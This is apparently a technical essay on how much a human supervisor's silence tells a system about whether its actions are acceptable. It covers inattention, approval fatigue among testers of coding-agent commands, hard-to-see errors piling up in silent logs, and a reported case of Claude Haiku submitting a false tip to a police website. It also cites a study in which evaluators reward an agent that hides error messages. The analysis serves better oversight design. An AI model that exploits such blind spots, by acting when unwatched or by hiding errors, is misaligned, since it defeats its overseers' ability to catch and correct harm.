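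A trainer's standards can also change as the learner improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog whose behaviour was scripted. In the last round, every dog took a safe but indirect route to its goal. On a scale from −50 to 50, people's feedback on its first step averaged +9.8 (praise) if the dog had previously behaved badly and −10.8 (criticism) if it had previously taken the best route.

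Their algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as a measure of how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour. This difference shrinks to zero as a good action becomes usual, which would explain why trainers stop praising what the learner has mastered. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes the same decline in praise. COACH leaves the policy unchanged without feedback, so the decline does not harm the policy, but the algorithm also learns nothing from silence.

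The decline is a bigger problem for SABL and I-SABL, which assume constant withholding probabilities. One participant in the rat-chasing study rewarded every correct response at first, then only some of them, while ignoring errors throughout. If such a trainer's μ+ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, silence stops being informative. An algorithm that keeps the old value will still assign a 61% chance of error after each silence, and may abandon behaviour the trainer was happy with.

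Changes of strategy were uncommon in short sessions. In the first study in *Learning Something from Nothing* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2014), trainers kept to one strategy in 85% of sessions, although 10 of the 64 sessions that began reward-focused ended balanced. In the household task, people trained 54 tasks more than once and changed strategy in 21 of them. Peng and colleagues found that in 71% of the changes, people went from mainly rewarding or mainly punishing to mostly staying silent. People who stopped punishing usually did so after the dog had carried out the command.

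### Choosing between instructions and estimates

Telling trainers what silence will mean takes little effort and applies from the first action, but they may not follow the instruction. Estimating each trainer's habits avoids that problem, but it only works if the quality of some actions is already known and the habits stay reasonably stable.

Strong habits show up quickly. Over ten good and ten bad placements, the reward-focused trainer in the table would be silent after one or two of the good ones and eight or nine of the bad. Weaker habits take longer to detect: if a trainer withheld 20% of rewards and 40% of punishments, the designer would need about 50 placements of each kind for the difference in silence rates to reach two standard errors.

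A designer can also combine the two approaches by explaining what silence will mean, ignoring silence at first, and starting to use it once the person's responses to known actions show that they are following the instruction. This delays learning a little, but the simulations suggest that the delay does much less harm than interpreting silence the wrong way round.

### Trainers who look away

An estimate of someone's habits can also include a constant rate of inattention. Suppose a trainer is watching with probability a, and is always silent otherwise. They then give only a fraction a of the rewards and punishments they would have given, which has exactly the same effect as raising the withholding probabilities:

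new μ+ = 1 − a(1 − μ+)

new μ− = 1 − a(1 − μ−)

If the punishment-focused trainer in the table watches half the time, μ+ rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and μ− from 0.1 to 0.55. The chance of an error after silence then rises from 4% to 13%. An algorithm that fits the two probabilities to this trainer's record will give the right answer without being told that inattention was the cause. The probit model of intervention couldn't do this, because it required the supervisor to catch almost all the worst errors.

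The method gives wrong estimates when attention varies over time. Suppose the same trainer watches throughout the first hour and leaves for the second. The fitted values are the same as before, so the algorithm estimates a 13% chance of an error after every silence. The true chance is 4% in the first hour and 20% in the second, when silence provides no information about errors.

Repeated silences make the mistake much worse. Suppose the arm packs the same item in the same way ten times, all within one of the two hours, and the trainer never responds. The algorithm treats the silences as independent and lowers its estimate of the chance that the packing is wrong to 0.2%. If the designer doesn't know which hour it was, the correct figure is 17%, because the trainer may have been absent for all ten. *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz,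 2018) extends policy shaping to account for the trainer's attention, which a record of rewards, punishments and silences does not contain.

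## Why unwatched behaviour looks approved

The packing supervisor in the first example was certainly watching. Suppose instead that they watch only half of the placements, so the attention probability, a, is 0.5. To stop a placement, the supervisor now has to be watching and then react to it. The chance of both is a × d for an unacceptable placement and a × f for an acceptable one, and silence takes up the remainder:

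P(silence | unacceptable) = 1 − a × d = 1 − 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.55

P(silence | acceptable) = 1 − a × f = 1 − 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.99

The likelihood ratio for silence is 0.55 / 0.99, or 0.556, compared with 0.102 for a supervisor who never looks away. One silence therefore lowers the odds of an error only from 0.25 to 0.139, a probability of 12%. A designer who assumes constant attention will calculate a probability of 2.5%.

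Counting 1,000 placements shows where the extra errors come from.

| | Watched and stopped | Watched, silent | Not watched, silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 90 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| Acceptable | 8 | 392 | 400 | 800 |
| Total | 98 | 402 | 500 | 1,000 |

The two silent columns look the same in the log, but 2.5% of placements are bad in the watched column and 20% are bad in the unwatched one, which is the arm's base rate. The 12% is an average of the two.

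Inattention doesn't weaken the evidence from an intervention. The likelihood ratio is (a × d) / (a × f), and a cancels, so a stopped placement is still 92% likely to be bad. A high share of justified stops therefore doesn't show that the supervisor was attentive. Even small lapses weaken the evidence from silence. If a supervisor watches 90% of the time, the chance of an error after silence is 4.6%, nearly double the figure for constant attention.

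### Repeated silence

Suppose the arm packs the same item the same way ten times, so the placements are either all acceptable or all unacceptable, and the supervisor never intervenes. How strongly this suggests approval depends on how correlated the supervisor's attention is from one placement to the next.

If the supervisor's attention is like a new coin toss each time, each silence multiplies the odds of an error by 0.556. Ten silences multiply the odds by 0.0028, which lowers the probability of an error to about 0.07%. Jeon and colleagues combine observations in this way.

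Now suppose the supervisor either stayed for all ten placements or was away for all ten, with equal probability.

P(ten silences | unacceptable) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

P(ten silences | acceptable) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.91

The ratio is 0.55, so the probability of an error is still 12%, as it was after one silence. A supervisor who was present would almost certainly have stopped a bad placement by the second or third attempt. If the placements are bad, the supervisor was almost certainly away, and further silence can't rule that out.

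The same reasoning gives a general limit. Let g be the chance that a watching supervisor stays silent for a whole period if the behaviour is acceptable, and b the chance if it is unacceptable. With probability 1 − a nobody is watching, and silence is certain. The odds that the behaviour is acceptable therefore rise by a factor of

[(1 − a) + a × g] / [(1 − a) + a × b]

The top is at most 1 because g is at most 1, and the bottom is at least 1 − a because b is at least 0. The factor therefore cannot exceed 1 / (1 − a), however long the period lasts and however observant the supervisor is when present. With a at 0.5 the limit is 2, so silence can raise the odds of an acceptable placement from 4 to at most 8, and the chance of an error can't fall below 11%.

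| Attention probability | Error after one silence | After ten, attention independent | After ten, attention constant | Lowest possible, attention constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.6% | under 0.001% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| 75% | 7.6% | under 0.001% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 12.2% | 0.07% | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| 25% | 16.3% | 2.0% | 16.4% | 15.8% |

A single silence from a watcher known to be present brings the figure down to 2.5%. When the designer doesn't know whether anyone was watching, even an unlimited number of uncorrected placements can't bring it that low unless the designer is about 90% sure that somebody was there.

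Beyond a certain point, more silence makes an error more likely. With constant attention and a at 0.5, the chance of an error is 11.4% after two silences and 18% after 100. Someone watching 100 good placements would probably have stopped one or two by mistake, so an unbroken silence suggests that the room was empty. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse the same effect in police line-ups. They assume that 1% of line-ups are biased in a way that leads 90% of witnesses to pick the suspect, guilty or not. No number of unanimous witnesses can then make guilt 95% certain, and past a certain number each additional witness lowers the probability of guilt, because unanimity becomes a sign that something is wrong with the line-up.

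It takes fewer silences to infer that the room is empty if the placements differ. If each of the ten independently has a 20% chance of being bad, a watching supervisor would stop about two of them, and would let all ten pass only 11% of the time. Ten silences in a row make it about 90% likely that nobody was there. The chance that any particular placement was bad is then 18%, which is higher than after a single silence.

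Real attention lies somewhere between the coin toss and the all-or-nothing case. In *Quantifying attention span across the lifespan* (Simon, Gallen and colleagues, 2023), people pressed a key whenever a square appeared in the top half of a screen. The longest stretch for which each person responded correctly and without unusual delay averaged 76 seconds in young adults. An arm that makes a placement every five seconds would complete about 15 in that time. Scattered lapses can also leave long gaps between them by chance, so *Learned saccade readiness varies with fluctuations in sustained attention* is better evidence that lapses cluster. In that experiment, people missed more targets, and responded wrongly more often, during periods when their reaction times were erratic.

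Recent events can also affect attention. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who had just seen the agent make a visible error resolved the hidden error in the next task in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, participants resolved the hidden error in 1 of 11 cases. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

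If a person stays attentive or inattentive for five placements at a time, and each stretch is independent of the others, ten silences are two pieces of evidence, and the chance of an error is 6.5%. A designer should count these stretches rather than placements. Absences can also last much longer than a lapse of concentration. The interviewee who watched YouTube while a coding agent worked could have missed everything the agent did in that run.

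### Inattentive and busy supervisors

An inattentive supervisor misses errors at random, regardless of what the arm is doing, so their lapses weaken the evidence about every kind of placement equally and the formulas above still apply. But the attention probability may change over time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more approval prompts.

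Supervisors predictably miss errors when something else needs their attention. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who run several coding agents at once, most often three. Turning away from their current task, even briefly, often led them to miss updates from the agents. Errors and requests for clarification needed an immediate response but were among the signals they missed most consistently. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, 58% of whom rated tracking changes across files, sessions or agents as very or extremely demanding.

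If the packing supervisor divides their time equally between three arms and says nothing, there is still a 15% chance of an error at each arm. That figure combines a 2.5% chance for the arm they are facing with a 20% chance for each of the other two, so a record of where the supervisor was looking would be very useful.

Some supervisors plan not to watch an agent while it works. Among the software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 69.2% interrupt, redirect or stop an agent during its work, and 52.3% check the result once it has finished, so some do both. When someone checks only at the end, their silence after the check is evidence about the result, or at least the parts they looked at, but their silence during the run is no evidence about the individual steps.

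Busy periods cause a further problem if the system also makes more mistakes then. Suppose half of the placements happen during a rush, when the arm gets 30% wrong and the supervisor is dealing with deliveries. The other half happen at quiet times, when the arm gets 10% wrong and the supervisor watches. Attention still averages 50% and the overall error rate is still 20%, but the share of silent placements that are bad rises from 12% to 16%. If the supervisor watched during the rush instead, it would be under 8%.

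The simple formula doesn't account for this because it uses the same attention probability for good and bad placements. The limit still holds if a is the chance that the supervisor is watching when an error happens. That chance is 25% for the supervisor who is busy during the rush, so silence can raise the odds of an acceptable placement by at most a third.

### Supervisors who can't see the problem

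An unaware supervisor looks at the right moment but lacks the information to judge. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four things an effective overseer needs: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. The unaware supervisor may lack only the facts, but being more alert does not make up for that. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden errors, compared with 17% for beginners.

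*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives a warehouse example. A robot proposes to grab an item from the top of a loaded rack. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way, but the operator can't see this from the floor and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. A safe grab is worth 430 to the operator and a hazardous one −840, so the average is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840, or +49. The operator therefore lets the robot go ahead, even though there is no penalty for stepping in. They would do the same if the bracket were sound. Because the operator is certain to stay silent in both cases, their silence leaves the chance of a hazard at 30%.

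A supervisor's lack of knowledge limits what repeated silence can show, just as constant absence does. Suppose the packing supervisor in the fragile item example always watches, but there is a 30% chance that they don't know the item is fragile. Repeated silence can then multiply the odds that the packing is acceptable by at most 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, and the chance of an error can't fall below 7%. Spreading the observations over several days doesn't help, because an uninformed supervisor may remain uninformed for months, whereas an absent one will probably be back tomorrow.

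### The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game

The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. The moves are the same, but the human and the AI assistant that replaces the robot each observe only part of the situation. Both receive the same payoff, so they have no conflict of interest, and the human is perfectly rational.

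In the File Deletion Game, the assistant has some code that should delete the human's files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which type of code it has. All four combinations of version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Payoff if the code runs | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
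| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the human switches the assistant off. On version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so the human lets the code run. Both decisions are right given what the human knows.

But the human blocks legacy code on version 1.0, where running it would have been worth +3, and allows it on version 2.0, where running it loses 1. The human therefore allows legacy code only when running it is a mistake. An assistant that treated this permission as approval would be wrong every time, even though the human was attentive, rational and free to intervene without penalty.

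Garber and colleagues mainly study when the assistant should wait. Always waiting earns 1 on average. The best arrangement earns 1.75. In it, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Permission then becomes reliable, because the human allows modern code only where it works. But the human doesn't supervise legacy code at all, even on version 2.0, where it does harm.

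They also prove that if the human's information already covers everything relevant that the assistant has observed, the assistant can always wait without losing anything. A designer needs this condition to interpret permission as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do. Giving the human only some of the missing information can make their permission less reliable. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, a human who sees only the first digit blocks all code on the version 1 systems, and everything they allow is beneficial. A human who sees the full version number also allows code on 1.1, because it is worth +0.5 there on average. This human earns more overall, but if the assistant always waits, the code they allow includes one type that loses 2 on version 1.1.

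The game has a single round, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Cases like the legacy code, where the meaning of silence is completely reversed, may well be rare. Tong's example, where silence isn't evidence either way, requires only a supervisor who can't see the fault and expects things to go well.

### Why hard-to-see errors collect in the silent record

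The packing supervisor's 90% detection probability is an average over all kinds of error. Suppose that 160 of the 200 bad placements are obvious and 40 are hard to see, and that a watching supervisor stops 99% of the obvious ones and 54% of the hard-to-see ones. The average is still 90%. A supervisor who always watches would miss 20 errors, about 18 of them hard to see. Hard-to-see errors therefore make up 20% of all the arm's errors but 92% of those that draw no intervention.

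Each kind of error appears in the silent record in proportion to its frequency multiplied by its value of 1 − a × d. The supervisor removes the errors they can recognise by intervening, and the rest remain. Errors that don't disturb the system's progress are especially likely to remain, since the people who supervised the arm in *Q-OIL* mostly reacted to stalls. Coding agents regularly produce such errors. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 39% of the developers said they often met plausible but incorrect output.

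When the supervisor pays less attention, more errors go uncorrected, but a smaller share of them are hard to see. If the supervisor watches half the time, 110 errors go uncorrected and only 27% of them are hard to see, because the errors made while the supervisor is away are an ordinary mix of easy and hard ones. Better attention therefore leaves far fewer uncorrected errors, but most of those are errors the supervisor would also miss on a second look.

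### Why more data doesn't remove the bias

A larger log reduces random error but not the bias, which arises because the log doesn't record whether the supervisor was watching. The half-attentive supervisor intervenes in 9.8% of placements. A fully attentive supervisor would intervene just as often if the arm got only 8.9% of its placements wrong. A designer who assumes full attention and estimates the error rate from the log will therefore put it at less than half its true value, and will conclude that only 1% of the placements without an intervention are bad, when the true figure is 12%. If attention varies independently from one placement to the next, both situations produce the same pattern of interventions, and more data won't distinguish them. If the supervisor's attention comes and goes in long stretches, the interventions will cluster, which is a useful clue, but an arm that performs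 worse on some days would produce clusters too.

Other signs of activity, such as typing, can mislead. Participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent 62% of the task not typing when they resolved a hidden error, and 43% when they missed it. Treating an idle keyboard as a sign of inattention would have discounted some of the most careful checking.

Statisticians use the term selective labels for a similar problem, in which a decision maker determines which outcomes are observed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines the recorded outcome as the true outcome multiplied by 1 if it was observed and 0 if not. In supervision, an error nobody noticed would therefore be recorded as 0, the same as no error. When the decision maker has information that is missing from the data, as a judge may, the paper gives only a range of possible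 values for some performance measures, and more data doesn't shrink that range to a single value.

The paper gets a single answer by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded features, whether an outcome is missing doesn't depend on what the outcome was. It also assumes that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. Random inattention is compatible with both assumptions, but an error that the supervisor can never recognise violates the second. Unlike court records, a supervision log also doesn't show which outcomes are missing.

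Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. If people choose the better of two recordings of an AI system's behaviour but see only part of what happened, even unlimited comparisons teach the system to do what looks best to them. In one example, two agents both fail to install some software, and the evaluator prefers the one that hid the error message. If the designer knows what evaluators believe about the parts they can't see, the comparisons sometimes reveal the right objective, but in other cases several objectives fit all the comparisons equally well.

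More data helps when a supervisor's lapses are random and the arm repeats the same behaviour. If a half-attentive supervisor has a 45% chance of stopping a bad packing each time, they will let it through ten times in a row only about once in 400 tries. But repetition doesn't help if the supervisor can't recognise the error.

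## Estimating how often supervisors miss errors

The share of errors a supervisor catches is a × d, the attention probability times the detection probability, and the miss rate is 1 − a × d. Most studies measure only the product. If people catch 60% of errors, they may have watched the whole time and recognised 60% of the errors, or watched 60% of the time and recognised every error that occurred in that time. Neither probability can exceed 1, so a and d must each average at least the catch rate, which is 60% in this case.

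### Sixty people and one robot arm

Wang and colleagues could measure exactly how often supervisors missed errors because they decided in advance which of their robot arm's placements would fail. The arm's task was to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. It was set to succeed in 25% of its 64 trials in the low-competence conditions and 75% in the high-competence conditions. In half of the planned failures, the arm headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the other half it missed the holes altogether.

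The arm also took either a short, direct path, an exaggerated path that revealed its target early, or a misleading path that first approached other targets. Ten people supervised each combination of competence and type of path. They believed the arm was learning from their corrections, though it was following a script.

The style of movement had no significant effect on how many failures people missed, but competence did. These are the published rates.

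| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| Planned failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Planned successes that people corrected | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Failures among uncorrected trials | 4.1% | 7.1% |

The first and third rows conflict. Each person in the low-competence conditions saw 48 planned failures, so missing 11.3% of them means leaving about 5.4 uncorrected. The third row divides a person's missed failures by all the trials that person left uncorrected, which can't be more than the 64 trials in total. Its average must therefore be at least 5.4 / 64, or 8.5%, but the published figure is 4.1%, and even the 7.1% from the other column would be too low.

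The number of corrections provides a second check. An appendix to the paper lists 1,411 corrections of the low-competence robot and 539 of the high-competence one. With 30 people in each group, the low-competence robot had 1,440 planned failures and 480 planned successes, and the high-competence robot had the reverse. The published rates imply about 1,287 corrections of the low-competence robot (1,440 × 0.887 + 480 × 0.020), which is 124 fewer than the appendix lists. The rates fit the listed counts much better if "low" and "high" are swapped in the first row.

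| | Corrections, low | Corrections, high | Failures among uncorrected trials, low | Failures among uncorrected trials, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1,411 | 539 | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Implied by the published miss rates | 1,287 | 608 | 25.7% | 1.0% |
| Implied by the exchanged miss rates | 1,409 | 567 | 7.9% | 4.0% |

If the labels in the third row of the published rates were also swapped by mistake, the reported 7.1% and 4.1% are close to the 7.9% and 4.0% in the last line. The labels for the needless corrections are probably right as published, because swapping them too makes the fit worse (1,447 and 455 corrections).

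This recomputation relies on published averages, and the paper's text and appendix use the original labels throughout. The swapped rates also imply almost 30 more corrections of the high-competence robot than the appendix lists. The figures can't all be right, and a mix-up of labels is the simplest explanation, but only the trial records could confirm it or rule it out.

By the recomputed figures, people missed 11.3% of the competent robot's failures and 2.8% of the incompetent robot's. Wang and colleagues had predicted this pattern because they expected people to trust a competent robot too much, but found the opposite, which surprised them. People did correct the incompetent robot later in its movement, so giving it the benefit of the doubt seems to have made them slower to correct it without making them miss more of its failures.

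The exchange also changes for which robot the supervisor's silence is less trustworthy. Silence divides the odds of a failure by about 8 for the competent robot and about 35 for the incompetent one, so it is weaker evidence of success for the competent robot. But the incompetent robot's odds of failure start at 3 to 1, against 1 to 3 for the competent one. After silence, about 8% of the incompetent robot's placements are failures, compared with 4% of the competent robot's.

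Wang and colleagues advise designers to be more cautious about treating a lack of correction as endorsement when the robot is highly competent. If the labels are swapped, this is good advice about how much an uncorrected trial should change a designer's estimate, but a bad guide to which robot's uncorrected trials contain more failures.

Exchanging the labels also affects the packing example, whose detection probability of 90% and false-alarm probability of 2% matched the published rates for the less competent robot. After the exchange, the rates are 97% and 2% for the less competent robot and 89% and 10% for the more competent one. Each of the example's values is still realistic, but they no longer occur together for either robot.

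Whichever labels are right, people caught 89% of one robot's failures and 97% of the other's, so a and d must both have averaged at least 89%. The conditions were favourable because the supervisors had nothing else to do, had practised correcting the arm, and were looking for failures that anyone with normal colour vision could recognise. These rates are best treated as an upper estimate for supervisors in ordinary work.

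People also missed more failures in the first half of the session. Leaving out the first 32 trials lowers the two miss rates from 11.3% to 8.2% and from 2.8% to 0.8%. Miss rates varied widely between people. In the group that missed 11.3% of failures, the standard deviation was 10.6 percentage points, so some people probably missed more than a fifth.

### When monitoring competes with other work

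In an early experiment on this problem, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people monitor an automated system that sometimes failed during a flight simulation. When people also had other flying tasks, they were worse at detecting failures if the automation's reliability stayed constant than if it varied, a problem the researchers called automation-induced complacency. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference.

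Comparing the two situations helps to separate a from d. If people detect nearly every failure when they have nothing else to do, they can evidently recognise the failures, so d is high. Any drop when they take on other work must come mainly from reduced attention. Suppose the packing supervisor catches 90% of bad placements when only monitoring and 54% when also answering the phone. If d is still 90% when they look, a has fallen to 0.54 / 0.90, or 60%.

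That calculation assumes that a distracted person who does look judges as well as an undistracted one. Someone who glances at a box between calls may see the jar but not have time to notice that it is cracked. Then d has also fallen, and the calculation overstates the drop in attention.

Automation doesn't always make people less watchful. In an air traffic control simulation, researchers did not find the drop in alertness and problem detection they expected when people used a fallible computer aid. The participants' task was monitoring, so the result is compatible with Parasuraman and colleagues' finding that detection was efficient when people had no competing work. Designers may therefore learn more from how much other work a supervisor has than from how automated the system is.

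### Supervised driving

In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself with a safety operator behind the wheel hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected the person 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified them as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its cars and for rarely checking whether operators followed its procedures, although Uber had the means to check.

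The operator took the wheel less than a second before the impact, so anyone looking only at the controls would think the operator was content with the driving for most of those 5.6 seconds. A labelling rule that marked the last two seconds before a takeover as bad would still have counted about three seconds of driving towards the pedestrian as approved.

The operator in Tempe could presumably have recognised a person in the road, so the problem was attention (a) rather than recognition (d). Investigators could tell this because a camera inside the car had recorded where the operator was looking. Such a recording gives an upper limit on attention, since a driver can face the road while thinking about something else. One crash can't show how often operators look away, especially when investigators examined the trip because it ended in a death.

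Researchers can use simulators to count misses without waiting for a crash. In one experiment, people monitored a partially automated car for hazards during a 40-minute drive. They detected fewer hazards as the drive went on and did worse when the monitoring was more demanding. They also reported high workload and stress, so having too little to do was probably not the only cause of their lapses.

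The opposite happened with Wang and colleagues' robot, where people missed fewer failures later on. Practice may have mattered more in that task and fatigue more in the car. A designer should therefore measure the catch rate separately for early and late periods.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Coding agents often ask before running a command, which gives the user an explicit chance to object. To test how well people use that chance, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command.

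At this catch rate, even clicking "approve", which should be stronger evidence than silence, is very weak evidence. If the packing supervisor had to approve every placement and refused 13.6% of the bad ones and 3% of the good ones, an approval would lower the chance of an error only from 20% to 18%. The 3% is borrowed from Claude Code users, who refuse that share of permission prompts in everyday use.

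The 13.6% catch rate alone doesn't show whether testers failed to read the command or read it without recognising the danger. If they recognised the danger in 90% of the commands they read, they read about 15% of the commands, and if they recognised it in half, they read about 27%.

The catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over a session, which suggests that inattention was a large part of the problem. An automated classifier's catch rate on the same commands stayed level, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention after many prompts "approval fatigue".

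Inattention doesn't seem to explain all the misses. The testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (14.6%), but only six of the 116 that it allowed (5.2%). If testers had missed commands only because they weren't reading, the two percentages should have been about the same. Some commands were apparently harder for both people and the classifier to recognise as dangerous, so d varied as well.

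The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may read more carefully when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment when it made the classifier the default in place of manual approval. Even so, approval of a single command would be strong evidence that the command was safe only if the catch rate were several times higher in real work.

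Approval rates from real work don't show how often supervisors miss errors. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many are clicking by reflex, but careful users would approve just as many if 97% of the commands were fine. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, either because they read plans more carefully or because plans more often need changing. The experiment could distinguish careful from reflexive approval of commands because the researchers knew that the substituted command was bad.

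Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions where users approved commands manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the classifier. These figures are evidence that harmful actions get past people in real projects, but they don't give a miss rate because they exclude harmful actions that users refused.

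In many sessions, commands run without a permission prompt that the user could refuse. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips these prompts, and about half of command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands in advance. If a log doesn't record whether a prompt appeared, a command that ran without one will look the same as one that somebody read and accepted.

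### What interruption rates leave open

Once a user lets a coding agent run without prompts, the main sign of supervision is how often they interrupt it. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt in about 9% of turns. As with the packing arm, very different combinations of error rate and attention would produce the same figure. The table shows three, using the packing supervisor's values of 90% for d and 2% for f.

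| Attention probability | Turns that contain an error | Chance of an error after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 18% | 11% |
| 25% | 39% | 33% |

An interruption rate of 9% is therefore consistent with both a reliable agent that is well supervised and an unreliable one that is mostly unwatched. It implies that users were paying attention in at least 9% of turns, but that minimum is too low to be much use.

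Knowing why users interrupt helps a little with this estimate. Claude classified the 500,000 interruptions in Anthropic's sample. In 32% of them, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. In another 19%, users had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. The interruptions in this last group aren't evidence of an error, and they amount to about 1.7% of experienced users' turns, close to the packing supervisor's false-alarm probability.

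A falling intervention rate is just as ambiguous. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. Fewer errors probably explain at least part of the fall, but a designer who saw only the interventions couldn't rule out that people had stopped checking.

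Data from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents, give a rough idea of how often a person was in a position to object. Some form of human involvement was apparent for 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. The true figures may be higher, because Anthropic can't see reviews that happen later in a customer's own systems. But people can be involved without paying attention, and the testers who approved the dangerous command were all involved.

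The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, which a user can easily watch in full, but about one in a thousand lasts more than 45 minutes. That is longer than the simulated drive in which people's detection of hazards declined. Silence throughout such a long turn is weak evidence that the user approved any particular step, unless something else shows that the user was following the work.

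### A false tip that nobody noticed

The people affected by an agent's mistake may not know that the agent exists. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. It filled in the site's form as if it were a person who remembered seeing someone matching a description near the scene.

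Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police on October 7. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the police department calling the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases found so far as having minimal real-world impact.

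The police were silent all that time because they didn't know there was anything to object to. Their website had marked the tip as spam, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that it never reached the unit that vets tips. The attention probability for that unit was therefore zero. Even if an officer had read the tip, d might have been low, because nothing in it identified the sender as an AI model. The officer could have dismissed it as useless without realising there was a company to complain to.

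In a sense the website rejected the tip, but that rejection stayed in the police department's records. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the police found the entry only after Anthropic contacted them. A developer who checks only its own logs for objections can miss one that someone else has already recorded.

Anthropic was supervising Claude and stopped the automated testing once it found the tip. Its earlier lack of intervention was no evidence that the submission was acceptable. Its instructions had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. Even an attentive reviewer might have let the tip pass if they checked only for breaches of those instructions.

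The delay matters for any system that waits a fixed time for complaints and then counts an action as approved. With a 30-day limit, such a system would have approved the false tip 42 days before Anthropic found it. Suppose people eventually complain about 60% of an agent's bad actions and never about its good ones, but only a quarter of the complaints arrive in the first month. If 20% of actions are bad, a month without a complaint only lowers the chance that an action was bad to 17.5%. Once all the complaints have had time to arrive, continued silence lowers it to 9%.

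The Philadelphia case can't supply those percentages. It became public because Anthropic found and reported it, and any count of similar submissions leaves out the ones nobody has found. To estimate how often such errors go unnoticed, a developer would need to check a random sample of the agent's actions, including those that drew no complaint.

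## Correcting for the chance that nobody was watching

One extra term repairs the models that assume a watching supervisor. With probability 1 − a nobody is watching, and silence is certain. With probability a somebody is, and the original model applies:

P(silence) = (1 − a) + a × P(silence if watching)

In the jar example, a watching supervisor stayed silent with probability 0.88 under the quick objective and 0.27 under the careful one. If the supervisor watches only half the time, the probabilities of silence become 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.94 and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.63. One silence then raises the probability of the quick objective from 50% to 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.63), or 60%, instead of the 77% it would reach if the supervisor were always watching. A stop still lowers it to 14%, because only a watching supervisor can stop the arm.

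The correction can change what the robot does next. In the off-switch game with this supervisor, waiting for permission was worthwhile as long as the probability of the quick objective was below about 75%. That threshold is the same for any a above zero, because an absent supervisor lets the action go ahead, which is also what happens if the robot doesn't ask. A robot that assumes constant attention passes the threshold after one silence, while one that allows for a half-attentive supervisor needs three silences if attention is independent from one occasion to the next.

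Only the average value of a matters for a single silence. A supervisor who is equally likely to watch 30% or 70% of the time averages 50%, and so also gives 60%. The designer also needs to know how attention varies when silences are repeated, because a long absence limits their combined evidence to a factor of 1 / (1 − a).

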